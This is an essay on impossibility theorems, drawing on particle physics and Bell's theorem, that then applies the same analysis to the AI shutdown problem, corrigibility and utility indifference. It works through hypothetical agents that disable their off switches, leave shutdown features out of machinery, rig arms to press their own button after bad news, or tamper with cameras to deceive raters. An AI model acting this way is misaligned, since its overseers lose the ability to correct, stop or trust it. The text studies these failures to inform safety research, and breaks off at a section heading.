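# Telling a genuine escape from an impossibility result about agents from a change of subject

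## What an impossibility result rules out and which parts of it can be changed

An impossibility result, which physicists usually call a no-go theorem, is a proof that a stated goal is incompatible with a stated set of assumptions. Mathematics, economics and physics have many such results, and so does the theoretical study of agents, which are systems that choose among actions in pursuit of some end. Researchers in that field have proved that certain demands on an agent conflict with one another, even though each seems reasonable on its own. Such a proof seldom ends the discussion. Someone relaxes an assumption or restates the problem and proves a positive result, and someone else replies that the restated problem was never the one people were worried about. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar complaint about Rudolf Carnap's exact substitutes for everyday concepts.

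An onlooker can try to settle which of them is right in roughly four ways. They can test whether the original failure recurs in the new model, list the new model's drawbacks, ask critics of the original proposal whether the new one satisfies them, or argue that the new question was the better one all along. All four depend on some way of breaking an impossibility result into parts, because we need to know which parts could be changed before we can tell which ones a reply has changed.

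### The parts of a no-go theorem

In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), a work in the philosophy of physics, Dardashti divides an impossibility result into its parts. He observes that mathematicians rarely disagree about what a theorem implies, whereas physicists do so constantly. They have argued for more than eighty years, for example, about what von Neumann's 1932 theorem on hidden variables ruled out. Dardashti attributes the difference to the structure of no-go theorems in physics, which have five elements, although people tend to look at only two of them.

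Dardashti defines a no-go result using five elements. The goal G is something a theorist hopes to achieve or, sometimes, to exclude. The physical assumptions P are claims such as the conservation of energy, and the mathematical structures M represent those assumptions and are used in the derivation. The framework F, in which the derivation takes place, may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory, or a model built for the purpose. The background commitments B are well-supported physical claims that the derivation does not use. A no-go result exists exactly when a consequence of P, expressed in M and derived within F, contradicts either G or B. The contradiction with B matters because it covers the case where the goal can be reached, but only by contradicting something physicists are not prepared to give up.

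Such a proof shows that five things are jointly inconsistent, so at least one of them must be given up, but choosing which one requires reasons from outside the proof. In practice people usually give up G, because nobody has yet established it, while the rest look like settled physics. But the rest vary greatly in how well supported they are. Experiments support the conservation of energy, while others are included because the derivation needs them or because most people in the field find them natural. Two scientists who rank the assumptions differently will draw different conclusions from the same proof, even if neither has made a mistake.

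Dardashti thinks that M gets less scrutiny than it deserves. An experiment can show that a given mathematical structure is too poor to represent some phenomenon, but it cannot show that every richer structure would also fail, and there is no complete list of mathematical structures to check. One can also give up only part of an assumption. If P₁ combines two claims, P₁ₐ and P₁ᵦ, then denying either one removes that particular contradiction, though a different theorem may still rule out what remains. He therefore advises treating a no-go theorem, at first, as a list of assumptions to examine for a way around the result.

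The "at first" matters because without it, the advice would keep any impossibility result from ever counting against G. Dardashti grants that if people vary M and P for years and each variation ends in a new theorem or in absurd physics, the case against G gets stronger. He also grants that the borders between the elements are vague and that changing one often forces a change in another.

### Changing an assumption and changing the goal

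He remarks, almost in passing, that proving a goal G impossible does not prove the same of a weaker goal G′ that G implies. For example, a proof that no lock can keep out every burglar for ever does not show that no lock can hold for an hour. Someone who builds the one-hour lock has therefore not got round the theorem, because it never applied to that lock.

This gives a distinction, though Dardashti does not draw it in these words. An *escape* from an impossibility result keeps G and obtains a positive result by dropping, weakening or replacing an assumption in P, a structure in M, the framework or a background commitment. A *change of subject* replaces G with G′, and succeeds because G′ does not express the *motivating concern*, the informal worry that led someone to write G down.

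The last clause is needed because a formal goal stands in for the concern behind it. Dardashti lists several reasons why physicists adopt a goal: an observation that existing theory cannot explain, a metaphysical picture, the past success of similar projects, or convenience in calculation. Different people can hold the same G for different reasons, and the same theorem then means different things to them. If the police always arrive within half an hour, a lock that holds for an hour is enough, and whoever wrote "for ever" overstated the worry. Moving to G′ loses nothing in that case. Conversely, a locksmith who keeps the original goal word for word but assumes that burglars carry no tools has formally changed only P, yet has not addressed the householder's worry. Asking which element has changed is therefore a good first step, but the answer does not settle whether the escape is genuine.

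### A worked example: joining two kinds of symmetry

Dardashti's main case, from particle physics in the 1960s, includes a change of subject, an escape that gives up too much, and an escape that most physicists accept.

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. Some symmetries act on space and time. Experiments give the same results if the laboratory is shifted by a metre, rotated, or set moving at constant speed. Together these transformations form the Poincaré group, and the particle properties associated with them are mass and spin (intrinsic angular momentum). Internal symmetries exchange kinds of particle without changing positions or times. Heisenberg's isospin symmetry, for instance, exchanges neutrons and protons, which the strong nuclear force affects in the same way. Every continuous symmetry has *generators*, operators that produce its smallest steps.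 The generators and their rules of combination make up a Lie algebra. These rules concern the commutator of two generators, AB − BA, which measures whether the order in which they act matters. When it is zero, the generators commute, and neither transformation affects the other.

The goal G was a single symmetry in which the internal and spacetime parts affect each other. Physicists wanted it for two reasons. The first was that protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass. The generators of shifts in space and time determine a particle's mass, so if isospin, the internal symmetry that turns a neutron into a proton, commutes with them, the two masses must be equal. A non-zero commutator would have allowed the difference. The second reason was unification. The internal symmetry SU(3) had sorted many newly discovered particles into families, but all the members of a family had the same spin.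 A larger symmetry, SU(6), joined a spin-½ family to a spin-3/2 family, though only by ignoring relativity in its treatment of spin. Physicists wanted a fully relativistic version.

Any two symmetry groups can easily be combined into their *direct product*, which has the generators of both groups, with every generator of the first commuting with every generator of the second. The result is formally one group, but because the two sets of generators commute, neither a mass gap nor a family of mixed spin follows. Physicists call this combination trivial. It achieves the goal "some group contains both symmetries", but this is a G′ that follows from G and that interested nobody, so offering the direct product as the solution would have changed the subject.

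One theorem after another showed that the direct product was the only way to combine the two algebras. In 1964 W. D. McGlinn proved this for the case where the combined algebra has no generators beyond those of its two parts and the internal symmetry commutes with rotations and changes of velocity. A year later Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh removed the first restriction and classified every way of placing the Poincaré algebra inside a larger Lie algebra with finitely many generators. He found four cases, one of which reduces to the direct product. The other three allow real mixing, but in ways he judged physically unreasonable. One of them needs more than four dimensions of translation, but space and time supply only four. Another generally spoils hermitian conjugation, an operation that quantum mechanics uses to guarantee that measured quantities are real numbers. In Dardashti's terms, the contradiction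 had moved from G to B. The mathematics no longer ruled out the goal, and the objection was to what one had to give up to reach it.

Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula then changed the framework. Their 1967 theorem concerns the S-matrix, the mathematical object connecting what goes into a particle collision with what comes out. This let them handle many particles at once and drop the limit to finitely many generators, but they needed new assumptions. They assumed that there are only finitely many types of particle below any given mass, that particles scatter off one another at almost all energies, and that the scattering varies smoothly (in the strong sense that mathematicians call analytic) with energy and angle. They also assumed a condition on the form of the generators that they called "both technical and ugly". Under these assumptions, the symmetry of the S-matrix must be a direct product.

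West's *Introduction to Rigid Supersymmetric Theories* explains the result intuitively. When two particles collide, conservation of momentum and angular momentum leaves only the scattering angle undetermined. A further symmetry that mixed with spacetime symmetry would add another conservation law, which would restrict the angle to certain discrete values. But scattering has to vary smoothly with the angle, and a smooth function can't be non-zero only at isolated points, so the particles would not scatter at all. West stresses that groups mixing the two symmetries do exist, but they lead to a world without interactions.

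Research on the question more or less stopped there. Yet between 1971 and 1974 three groups of physicists, in Moscow, in Kharkov and in the West, found symmetries that join the two kinds non-trivially. None of them was trying to get round Coleman and Mandula, and according to Dardashti their first papers do not cite the theorem. Without quite realising it, they had changed M. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that a Lie algebra represents the symmetry, which means that all the rules concern commutators. The new symmetries also use the *anticommutator*, AB + BA. Mathematicians had described such structures, called graded Lie algebras, in the mid-1950s. Their even generators obey commutator rules as before, while the anticommutator of two odd generators gives an even one. In the simplest version, this even generator is, up to a constant, the generator of a shift in space and time. Each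 odd generator also turns a boson (a particle of whole-number spin) into a fermion (one of half-odd spin) or the reverse, so this symmetry, which physicists call supersymmetry, puts particles of different spin in one family.

By the definition above, this is an escape, because it keeps the goal and the physical assumptions and replaces one piece of mathematics with a more general one. It also gives up little. *Flavour and Higgs physics near the Fermi scale* (2013) remarks that the restriction to commutators, unlike causality or locality, seems to have no particular physical reason behind it. In *All Possible Generators of Supersymmetries of the S-Matrix*, Haag, Lopuszanski and Sohnius (1975) repeated the Coleman-Mandula analysis with odd generators allowed. They found that where all particles have mass, the odd generators must carry spin ½ and the remaining rules leave very little freedom.

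It is less clear whether supersymmetry gave the physicists of 1964 what they wanted. Haag and colleagues write that it fuses internal and spacetime symmetry "in some sense", and reserve the phrase "complete fusion" for theories without mass. The ordinary internal generators still commute with the whole Poincaré group, as Coleman and Mandula require, and only the odd generators link the two kinds of symmetry. Each generator connects only particles of equal mass, so supersymmetry was no help to anyone who wanted G to explain the mass difference between the proton and the neutron. That motive lapsed anyway once it emerged that both particles consist of quarks. Supersymmetry did put particles of different spin in one family, which was another reason for wanting G, though it pairs bosons with fermions, while the two families that SU(6) had joined were both fermions. Supersymmetry is as good an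 example of an escape as physics offers, but it answers one of these motivating concerns much better than the other.

### Two questions about Bell's theorem

Unlike in the symmetry case, where everybody could state the same goal, the goal in the case of Bell's theorem comes in two versions. Two entangled particles travel far apart, and Alice measures the spin of one while Bob measures the spin of the other. If each outcome depends only on the local setting and on whatever the particles carried from their common source, then a certain sum of correlations, over two settings for Alice and two for Bob, can never exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts 2√2, about 2.83, for suitable settings, and experiments have confirmed its predictions.

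Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, separates two questions. The "theoretical" question is whether a locally causal description of nature, in which influences travel no faster than light, can replace the quantum one. The "practical" question is whether we can build a classical machine that reproduces the quantum statistics. We can do this for the singlet state, a standard entangled pair, with a single bit of communication. The machine has two devices, Alice's and Bob's, which share two randomly chosen directions in advance. Alice's device computes its outcome from her setting and the first direction. It then sends Bob's device one bit, which records whether her setting's dot products with the two directions have the same sign. Bob's device uses the bit to decide whether to add or subtract the two directions, and computes its outcome from the result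 and his setting. The resulting correlations exactly match the quantum predictions.

Bell's theorem does not forbid secret signals slower than light from producing the correlations, because nobody can observe a correlation until the two outcomes are in one place, and the signals have time to pass before then. As an account of nature, such signalling is a conspiracy theory, and Cuffaro would not spend research money on closing the loophole. But it is a respectable account of a machine, since somebody designed the machine to produce those numbers. Cuffaro imagines a man who claims that a sealed black box in an airport hangar is a quantum computer. A sceptic can give a good reply by sketching a classical blueprint with a few extra parts, but not one with exponentially many, because nobody could have built it.

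The order of strength among theorems can differ between the two questions. Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger found a three-particle state for which the conflict with local causality shows up in a single run, whereas Bell's theorem needs statistics over many runs, and physicists have often called the three-particle result the stronger one. Yet for n particles in a state of this type, n − 2 bits of communication are enough to reproduce the measurements on which the proof relies, so the theorem does not rule out building a machine that reproduces them. The practical question also has impossibility results, which come from statistical correlations. Cuffaro expected to find them with three or more particles. According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), two are enough if each is more complex than a spin-½ particle. For a pair of entangled four-dimensional systems, no bounded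 amount of classical communication reproduces every correlation exactly, though a finite average amount can.

Dardashti uses Cuffaro's distinction to illustrate the remark about G and G′. A one-bit machine does not escape Bell's theorem, because the theorem's usual goal was a theory of the world. Proposing the machine is not a mistake either, since Cuffaro says openly that he is asking a new question and thinks it worth asking for its own sake. He objects only to letting it replace the old one. He points out to those who hold that physics is fundamentally about manipulating information that, on the practical question, the three-particle correlations are no more mysterious than a pair of odd socks. Yet the correlations do surprise physicists, and anyone who says that only the practical question exists has to explain why.

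### Agents, and three worries about them

The same anatomy applies to theorems about agents. Most of these describe an agent by a *utility function*, u, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. Since an agent rarely knows what its actions will lead to, it also needs probabilities. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability given that action:

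EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × u(outcome)

An *expected utility maximiser* picks the action for which this sum is largest. A delivery robot might assign a utility of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time and 0 to a late one, which it can do without feeling anything about parcels. A route with a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time then has an expected utility of 9, and the robot prefers it to a route with an 80 per cent chance.

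In a theorem about such agents, G is the behaviour that the designers ask for. P covers what they assume about the agent, the people around it and the world. M includes utility functions, probabilities and formal logic, and F is typically a small model with a few moves. B might include the requirement that the agent still do something useful, which rules out an agent that does nothing. Three motivating concerns recur, each with a *failure case*, a concrete scenario in which the agent does the feared thing for a reason one can state.

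An agent may have reason to resist being shut down. Suppose a robot values completing a delivery at 10 and being switched off at 0. It is certain to complete the delivery unless its operators press the off switch, which it expects with probability one half. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 5 and disabling it first has an expected value of 10, so the robot disables it. If the robot valued being switched off at more than 10, it would try to get itself switched off instead. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes that instruction, and is otherwise competent. *Corrigibility* is the broader property of tolerating or assisting correction by the people responsible for the agent.

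In *value learning*, a machine infers what people want from what they do or say, so it can misinterpret their mistakes as preferences. A woman who wants to catch the 8.15 train might misread the timetable and arrive at 8.30. A machine that treats every action as a competent choice would infer that she wanted to miss her train. To avoid this error, it needs information about which of her actions were mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't identify them.

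The third is an agent that cannot trust its own successor. A *reflective agent* reasons about itself, about agents that it builds, or about agents that reason about it. Suppose a reflective agent designs an improved version of itself, and both act only on what they can prove. The natural way for the agent to justify trusting its successor would be to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the same proof system, this would also prove that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The agent must then find a weaker ground for trust, or refuse to build a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

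## The view that the original failure must be posed again and answered

One way to judge a claimed escape is to put the delivery robot that disables its own off switch into the new model, along with the switch and the robot's reason for disabling it, and see what the robot does. A positive theorem isn't enough on its own, because its formal goal may no longer match the original worry after the problem was restated. The failure case stays closer to that worry, since people feared that a robot would disable its switch before anyone had formally defined shutdown.

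### Researchers who work this way

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the property of corrigibility in *Corrigibility*. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Before they do any mathematics, they dismiss two obvious remedies with a short story about how each one fails.

One remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it will listen to people. The off-switch game is a later, more careful model of this idea. Suppose the programmers tell a machine to maximise everybody's internal satisfaction, and count on voicing their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

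The other remedy is to add penalties for actions such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for a way to do so that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Even if it never finds one, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The comparison implies that an answer must remove the agent's reason for making the bad choice, and that blocking one way of acting on that reason isn't enough.

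Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a working method in 2021 that consists almost entirely of this exchange. He proposes an algorithm, looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction, revises the algorithm, and starts again. In one of his examples, an AI predicts what its cameras would record after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, the best-rated plan could be one in which it tampers with the cameras to show people something pleasing but false. Christiano's next proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. He finds that the same failure could still occur, because the AI may know things about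 events off screen that the assistants cannot extract.

He also rejects any algorithm so impractical that nobody would use it, so a machine that does nothing can't pass the test. If every algorithm he can think of fails in the same story, he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out, or try to combine his stories into an argument that the task is impossible. On this view, an impossibility result is a generalisation from a set of failure cases. Christiano finds a precedent in early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into definitions. Because the stories came first, researchers could use them to test the definitions.

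Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) applies a test of this kind to whole research programmes. The failure is what he calls the sharp left turn, in which a system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He asks whether each plan, if it worked, would deal with this. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that keeping a highly capable system aimed at truth is at least as hard as keeping it aimed at anything else, such as making diamonds, so the plan assumes something nobody knows how to do. Another was to divide AI into narrow services, none of them dangerous alone, which he regards as an attempt to avoid the problem. He is more favourable to John Wentworth's search for a common format in which all minds store their concepts.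 He doubts that it will succeed, but thinks it would resolve a large part of the failure if it did.

Most of the post consists of imagined dialogues, and Soares warns that he has probably misrepresented the people in them. His verdicts are less valuable than two distinctions he keeps to. He separates whether a plan would answer the failure from whether the plan will work. He also separates objecting to the problem from solving it, so someone who doubts that the failure will ever happen may have a good objection but has not offered a solution.

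### Three outcomes

None of these authors wrote down a procedure for judging escapes from impossibility results, but they share a habit, described below.

1. Write out the failure case: the agent's options, what it knows when it chooses, and why the bad option comes out best.
2. Find the counterpart of each of these in the new model.
3. Work out what the agent in the new model does, and why.

The new model may *block the failure for a stated reason*. The robot could still disable the switch, but it would gain nothing by doing so, and we can point to the part of the model that removed the gain. The model may instead *assume the failure absent*, for instance through a premise that the robot cannot reach its switch. This may be acceptable. If the switch is in a locked room on another floor, the premise is true and can be checked. Lastly, the failure may be *impossible to express*. If the robot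 in the model chooses only between delivery routes, none of its actions affect the switch. A theorem that the robot never disables the switch could then be true of the model, but we could not infer anything from it about robots that are physically able to do so.

Assuming a failure away is easy to confuse with leaving it out of the model, because in both cases the feared action does not occur. The omission is harder to criticize because, unlike an assumption, it isn't stated, so somebody has to notice it first. When a model cannot express the failure, the sensible response is to enlarge the model until it can, then run the test again. If the proposer refuses to allow this, the charge of having changed the subject begins to look fair.

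### Paying the agent for being shut down

Utility indifference is a good proposal to try this on because Soares and colleagues already did much of the work when they examined it in 2015. They list five things that a solution to the shutdown problem must do.

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or otherwise bring about a press.
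4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal task.

In the model, the agent takes a first action, a₁, learns from an observation, o, whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action, a₂. The programmers must combine two utility functions into a single function, U. U_N is their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want done, and U_S rewards shutting down.

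The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that running has utility 10, shutting down has utility 3, preventing the press reduces utility by 1, and the press otherwise has a probability of one half. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5, while preventing the press has 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent prevents it.

Making shutdown more valuable can stop the agent from preventing the press, but making it too valuable can lead the agent to cause one. In this example, the agent prevents the press if shutdown is worth less than 8. If causing a press also reduces its utility by 1, the agent causes one when shutdown is worth more than 12. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general, and they think the upper one may be more dangerous, because an agent that badly wants to be off but cannot reach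 its own button might do something harmful on purpose to make its programmers press it.

When shutdown is worth between 8 and 12, the agent leaves the button alone, but only because meddling would lower its utility too much. If meddling lowers its utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. A value that is right today can also become wrong later. Suppose the programmers set the value of shutdown at exactly 10, and the agent then has a stroke of luck that makes running worth 20. Leaving the button alone is now worth 15, and preventing the press is worth 19.

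Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, replaces the fixed value with a payment that moves with the agent's prospects. In the version that the paper analyses,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

where the compensating term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

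and E[… | …; a₁] is the average that the agent expects on that condition, having taken the first action a₁. The first half of f pays the agent everything it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes the reason to prevent a press. The second half takes away what it expects from being shut down, which removes the reason to cause one.

In the example, f is 10 − 3 = 7. Leaving the button alone is now worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (3 + 7) = 10, and preventing the press is still worth 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. If good luck makes running worth 20, f rises to 17, so leaving the button alone is worth 20 and preventing the press is worth 19. Adding f also doesn't give the agent a reason to ignore the button once someone has pressed it, because f is then a fixed amount that the agent receives whatever it does next, and shutting down still scores higher on U_S than carrying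 on.

The result also holds for other numbers. Call the agent's expected value without a press V. The compensation makes its expected value with a press V as well. If the press has probability p, the total is pV + (1 − p)V, which equals V for any p. So the agent will not give up any value merely to make a press more or less likely. The original robot has the same options as before but no longer has a reason to choose the bad one, which makes this a very clear case of a failure blocked for a stated reason.

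### The variants

A sceptic may rightly object that blocking one failure case shows little about similar cases. Soares and colleagues go on to describe two variants of the original case, and utility indifference fails in both.

Neither failure could have come up in the paper's first, smaller model. In that model the value of a shutdown depended only on the agent's final action, so it made no difference whether the agent had earlier built a machine that nobody could stop. The agent also observed only whether someone had pressed the button, so it could receive no other news, good or bad. The failures appeared only in the larger model, where the value of shutdown could also depend on the first action and the observation could include other facts.

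The first failure concerns successors and subsystems. Suppose an agent is about to start a construction project and must write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include a feature that stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button, or leave it out. Including the feature takes slightly more work, so the project is worth 9.9 with it and 10 without it. If someone presses the button, U_S gives 3 when the machines stop and −1,000 when they keep running with nobody in charge. With the feature, the compensation is 9.9 − 3 = 6.9, so the agent ends up with 9.9 after a press. Without it, the compensation is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent ends up with 10. The agent leaves the feature out to gain 0.1, because the compensation covers the whole disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however great the harm.

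By the same reasoning, the agent would not use any resources to keep its own button working. Preserving the button was part of the technique's stated aim, not a demand that critics added later. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference page on the technique, includes in that aim an AI that *wants* to preserve the switch and what the switch does, even when the AI can modify itself.

Adjusting the formula doesn't help much. An agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N until someone presses the button will take the extra tenth of a point, because a maximiser of U_N would. The fifth demand, read strictly, therefore contradicts the fourth. Soares and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what the demands should mean, and in particular how much effort an agent should put into remaining stoppable. The answer can't be "whatever it takes", because an agent with that instruction might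 use up enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. They report that Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this failure, but produces an agent that acts as if it had false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

The second failure is stranger, because the agent behaves as though a commitment to press the shutdown button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin, and that on U_N heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The compensation depends on what the agent expects *given that the button is not pressed*, and once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

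A coin and an arm are harmless, but an agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events disappoint it, so that people shut it down in exactly those cases. If its programmers are inclined to shut it down after something it regards as very good news, it also has a reason to change their inclinations. So the agent still tampers with the button, and the second and third demands both fail. The earlier proof correctly showed that the agent gains nothing by changing how likely a press is, but the agent can gain a great deal by changing which events a press goes with.

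A third case falls under the remaining outcome. The construction takes U_S as given, which assumes that the programmers already know how to describe a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of the controls of its machinery at once. If it first had to take down what it had built, parts of it would have to keep running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues openly exclude these failures by assumption.

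How much passing a single case counts in a proposal's favor depends on why the proposal passes. A fixed shutdown value of 10 passes because two numbers happen to match, so we should expect it to fail when either changes. The compensating term passes because the probability of a press cancels out, so it also handles every action whose only advantage is to change that probability. The reason for a pass can also suggest where to look for the next failure. For example, the term that cancels the agent's interest in whether a press occurs also cancels its interest in whether a shutdown goes well.

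This makes the search for variants less haphazard, but there is still no rule for when to stop. Christiano does not expect to prove safety. At best he hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people try to find a plausible failure story and can't. He also admits that deciding when a story is detailed enough to count takes judgement. The test is therefore much better at rejecting proposals than at certifying them.

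### Failures that belong to the model

Someone whose proposal has failed may also reply that the failure comes from the model and would never occur in a real machine. The 2015 model is open to this reply because it has three steps, an agent that knows all the relevant probabilities, and a utility function written out in full. Soares and colleagues call it a toy, and think it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigibility will look nothing like it.

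To find out, we can change the suspect feature and pose the failure again. The coin case does seem to depend on the agent working out its compensation by *conditioning* on there being no press. Soares and colleagues note the resemblance to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be gladdest to learn one had taken, and which the philosopher David Lewis accused of "managing the news". They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. Suppose the agent instead receives what it would have had *with the same coin* and no press. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent then receives nothing. The arm is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, no more than watching, so the agent loses its reason to build it. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* develops a counterfactual design of this general kind, in which the agent consists of several subagents, each with its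 own utility function and each reasoning as if the button were in a different state.

The construction case is harder to explain away. Soares and colleagues think it reveals a fundamental problem with the balancing technique, because an agent that receives full compensation for a shutdown is also compensated for whatever it has done to make the shutdown worse. Changing how the agent calculates probabilities does not fix this.

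Christiano tests his own stories in the same way. One of them involved an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, and so never needs the concepts that people use. He noticed that this was impossible, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. The proposal he was attacking then seemed safe, until he considered a more realistic AI whose picture of the world was coarser but still foreign to humans. That AI raised the same difficulty, so the problem didn't depend on the impossible simulation.

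Soares and colleagues (2015) assume throughout that the agent maximises expected utility. People and companies do not do so consistently, and perhaps a capable machine need not either. Soares and colleagues allow that a solution may have to abandon the framework, though they do not know what would replace it. The difficulty does not depend on their particular formulas, since Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, derives similar behaviour from a few innocuous-seeming conditions, though his theorems hold only under those conditions. MIRI's researchers are confident that the trouble is general. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post that sets out their position, says that this confidence draws on technical intuitions they developed during their own research, and that an outsider may reasonably not share them. That concession seems right. A failure in a toy model shows what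 a solution within that model has to overcome, but not that real agents will fail. Still, anyone who says that real agents will escape it should name the feature that lets them.

The test can also accept a proposal that a checklist would reject. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, recommends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, because an AI that slipped out of human control would then turn itself off and leave people unharmed. This contradicts the third of the 2015 demands, so anyone who held Goldstein to the list would say that he had changed the subject. But the worry behind that demand was that an agent that wanted to be off might harm people to get its button pressed, and Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that could not press the button itself. Goldstein points out that an agent with access to its own button will simply press it. That blocks the failure for a stated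 reason, but an agent that presses its button straight away will not do any work, so a useful one presumably has to have the button out of reach, at least for a time. The 2015 worry then applies unchanged. Goldstein does not claim that such harm is impossible, but argues that the danger is less serious than it appears.

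## The view that any assumption may be dropped if its price is counted

Goldstein drops one of the 2015 demands and in return gets an agent that switches itself off if it slips out of human control. A failure case can show what such an agent would do, but not whether the exchange is a good one. Some researchers therefore judge an escape by what it gives up. On this view, anyone may drop any assumption of an impossibility result, as long as they list everything the new model loses and the result is worth the loss.

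On this view, every escape from an impossibility result gives something up, so dropping an assumption is not in itself a fault. An escape should be judged by how much it gives up. Physicists judged attempts to join internal and spacetime symmetry this way, concluding that O'Raifeartaigh's algebras gave up too much and supersymmetry gave up little.

Thornley recommends a short form of this method for the shutdown problem. He suggests going through the conditions of an impossibility theorem one at a time and asking whether we could train a useful agent to violate the condition, and whether violating it would help to keep the agent under control. A fuller ledger, which generalises his two questions and comes from no single author, has four headings:

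- the condition that the new model drops;
- whatever it newly assumes about the agent, the people or the world;
- the performance, computation or guarantees that it loses;
- the failures that appear in it and did not appear before.

Dropping an assumption can reduce performance, require a new assumption or remove a guarantee, and these consequences are not equally easy to assess. We can often measure a loss of performance in advance, and it recurs whenever the relevant situation comes up. A new assumption does no harm if it is true, but may undo the whole result if it is false. A lost guarantee can be hard to notice, since an agent that has passed a thousand tests may look just like one with a proof of safety.

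### Why a useful agent tampers with its button

Soares and colleagues proved their results for expected utility maximisers. The theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper cover a wider class of agents, which have preferences between *lotteries* but need not have a utility function. A lottery is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. A history, which Thornley calls a trajectory, is the whole sequence of what the agent does and what happens around it until it shuts down.

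The agent has three options. If it leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with a certain probability, say one half. If it tries to prevent the press, the probability falls, say to 0.1, and if it tries to cause a press, the probability rises, say to 0.9. Its choice affects these probabilities and nothing else. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

1. Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
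2. It thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get next after each option, and judges the option by that.
3. It doesn't mind tampering as such. Two histories that differ only in whether it tried to tamper with the button are equally good to it.
4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care how a given amount of probability divides between them.
5. Its preferences are transitive. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
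6. It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the one, with the other as the alternative, to a lower chance.

Suppose that the delivery robot would rather carry on than shut down. It doesn't mind tampering as such, so it finds carrying on equally good whether or not it has tampered, and it finds shutting down equally bad either way. By transitivity, it then prefers carrying on to shutting down, whatever it did to the button beforehand. Looking one step ahead, it sees a 90 per cent chance of carrying on if it prevents a press, 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, and 10 per cent if it causes a press. It wants the highest chance of the outcome it prefers, so it prevents the press. By the same reasoning, a robot that would rather shut down causes a press. The strength of the preference makes no difference, because the robot loses nothing by tampering in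 this setting.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference either way. Thornley shows that useful agents will rarely lack a preference if they also satisfy *completeness*. Given any two lotteries, a complete agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal, but never finds them incomparable.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it can discover from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. If it is complete, it must find them exactly equal. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so by transitivity it also prefers a long run with 3 facts to a short run with 3. The agent can therefore find each short run equal to at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short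 run with a long one, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of them.

The time and effort that tampering takes in practice protect the button less than one would hope. An agent might prefer discovering 101 facts at its second step to discovering 50 at its first, which takes only modest patience. It might also not care whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. Thornley proves that such an agent would give up the 50 facts at the first step if doing so let it prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. A more patient agent would give up more to prevent a shutdown, and an impatient agent is not very useful.

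### What each condition would cost to drop

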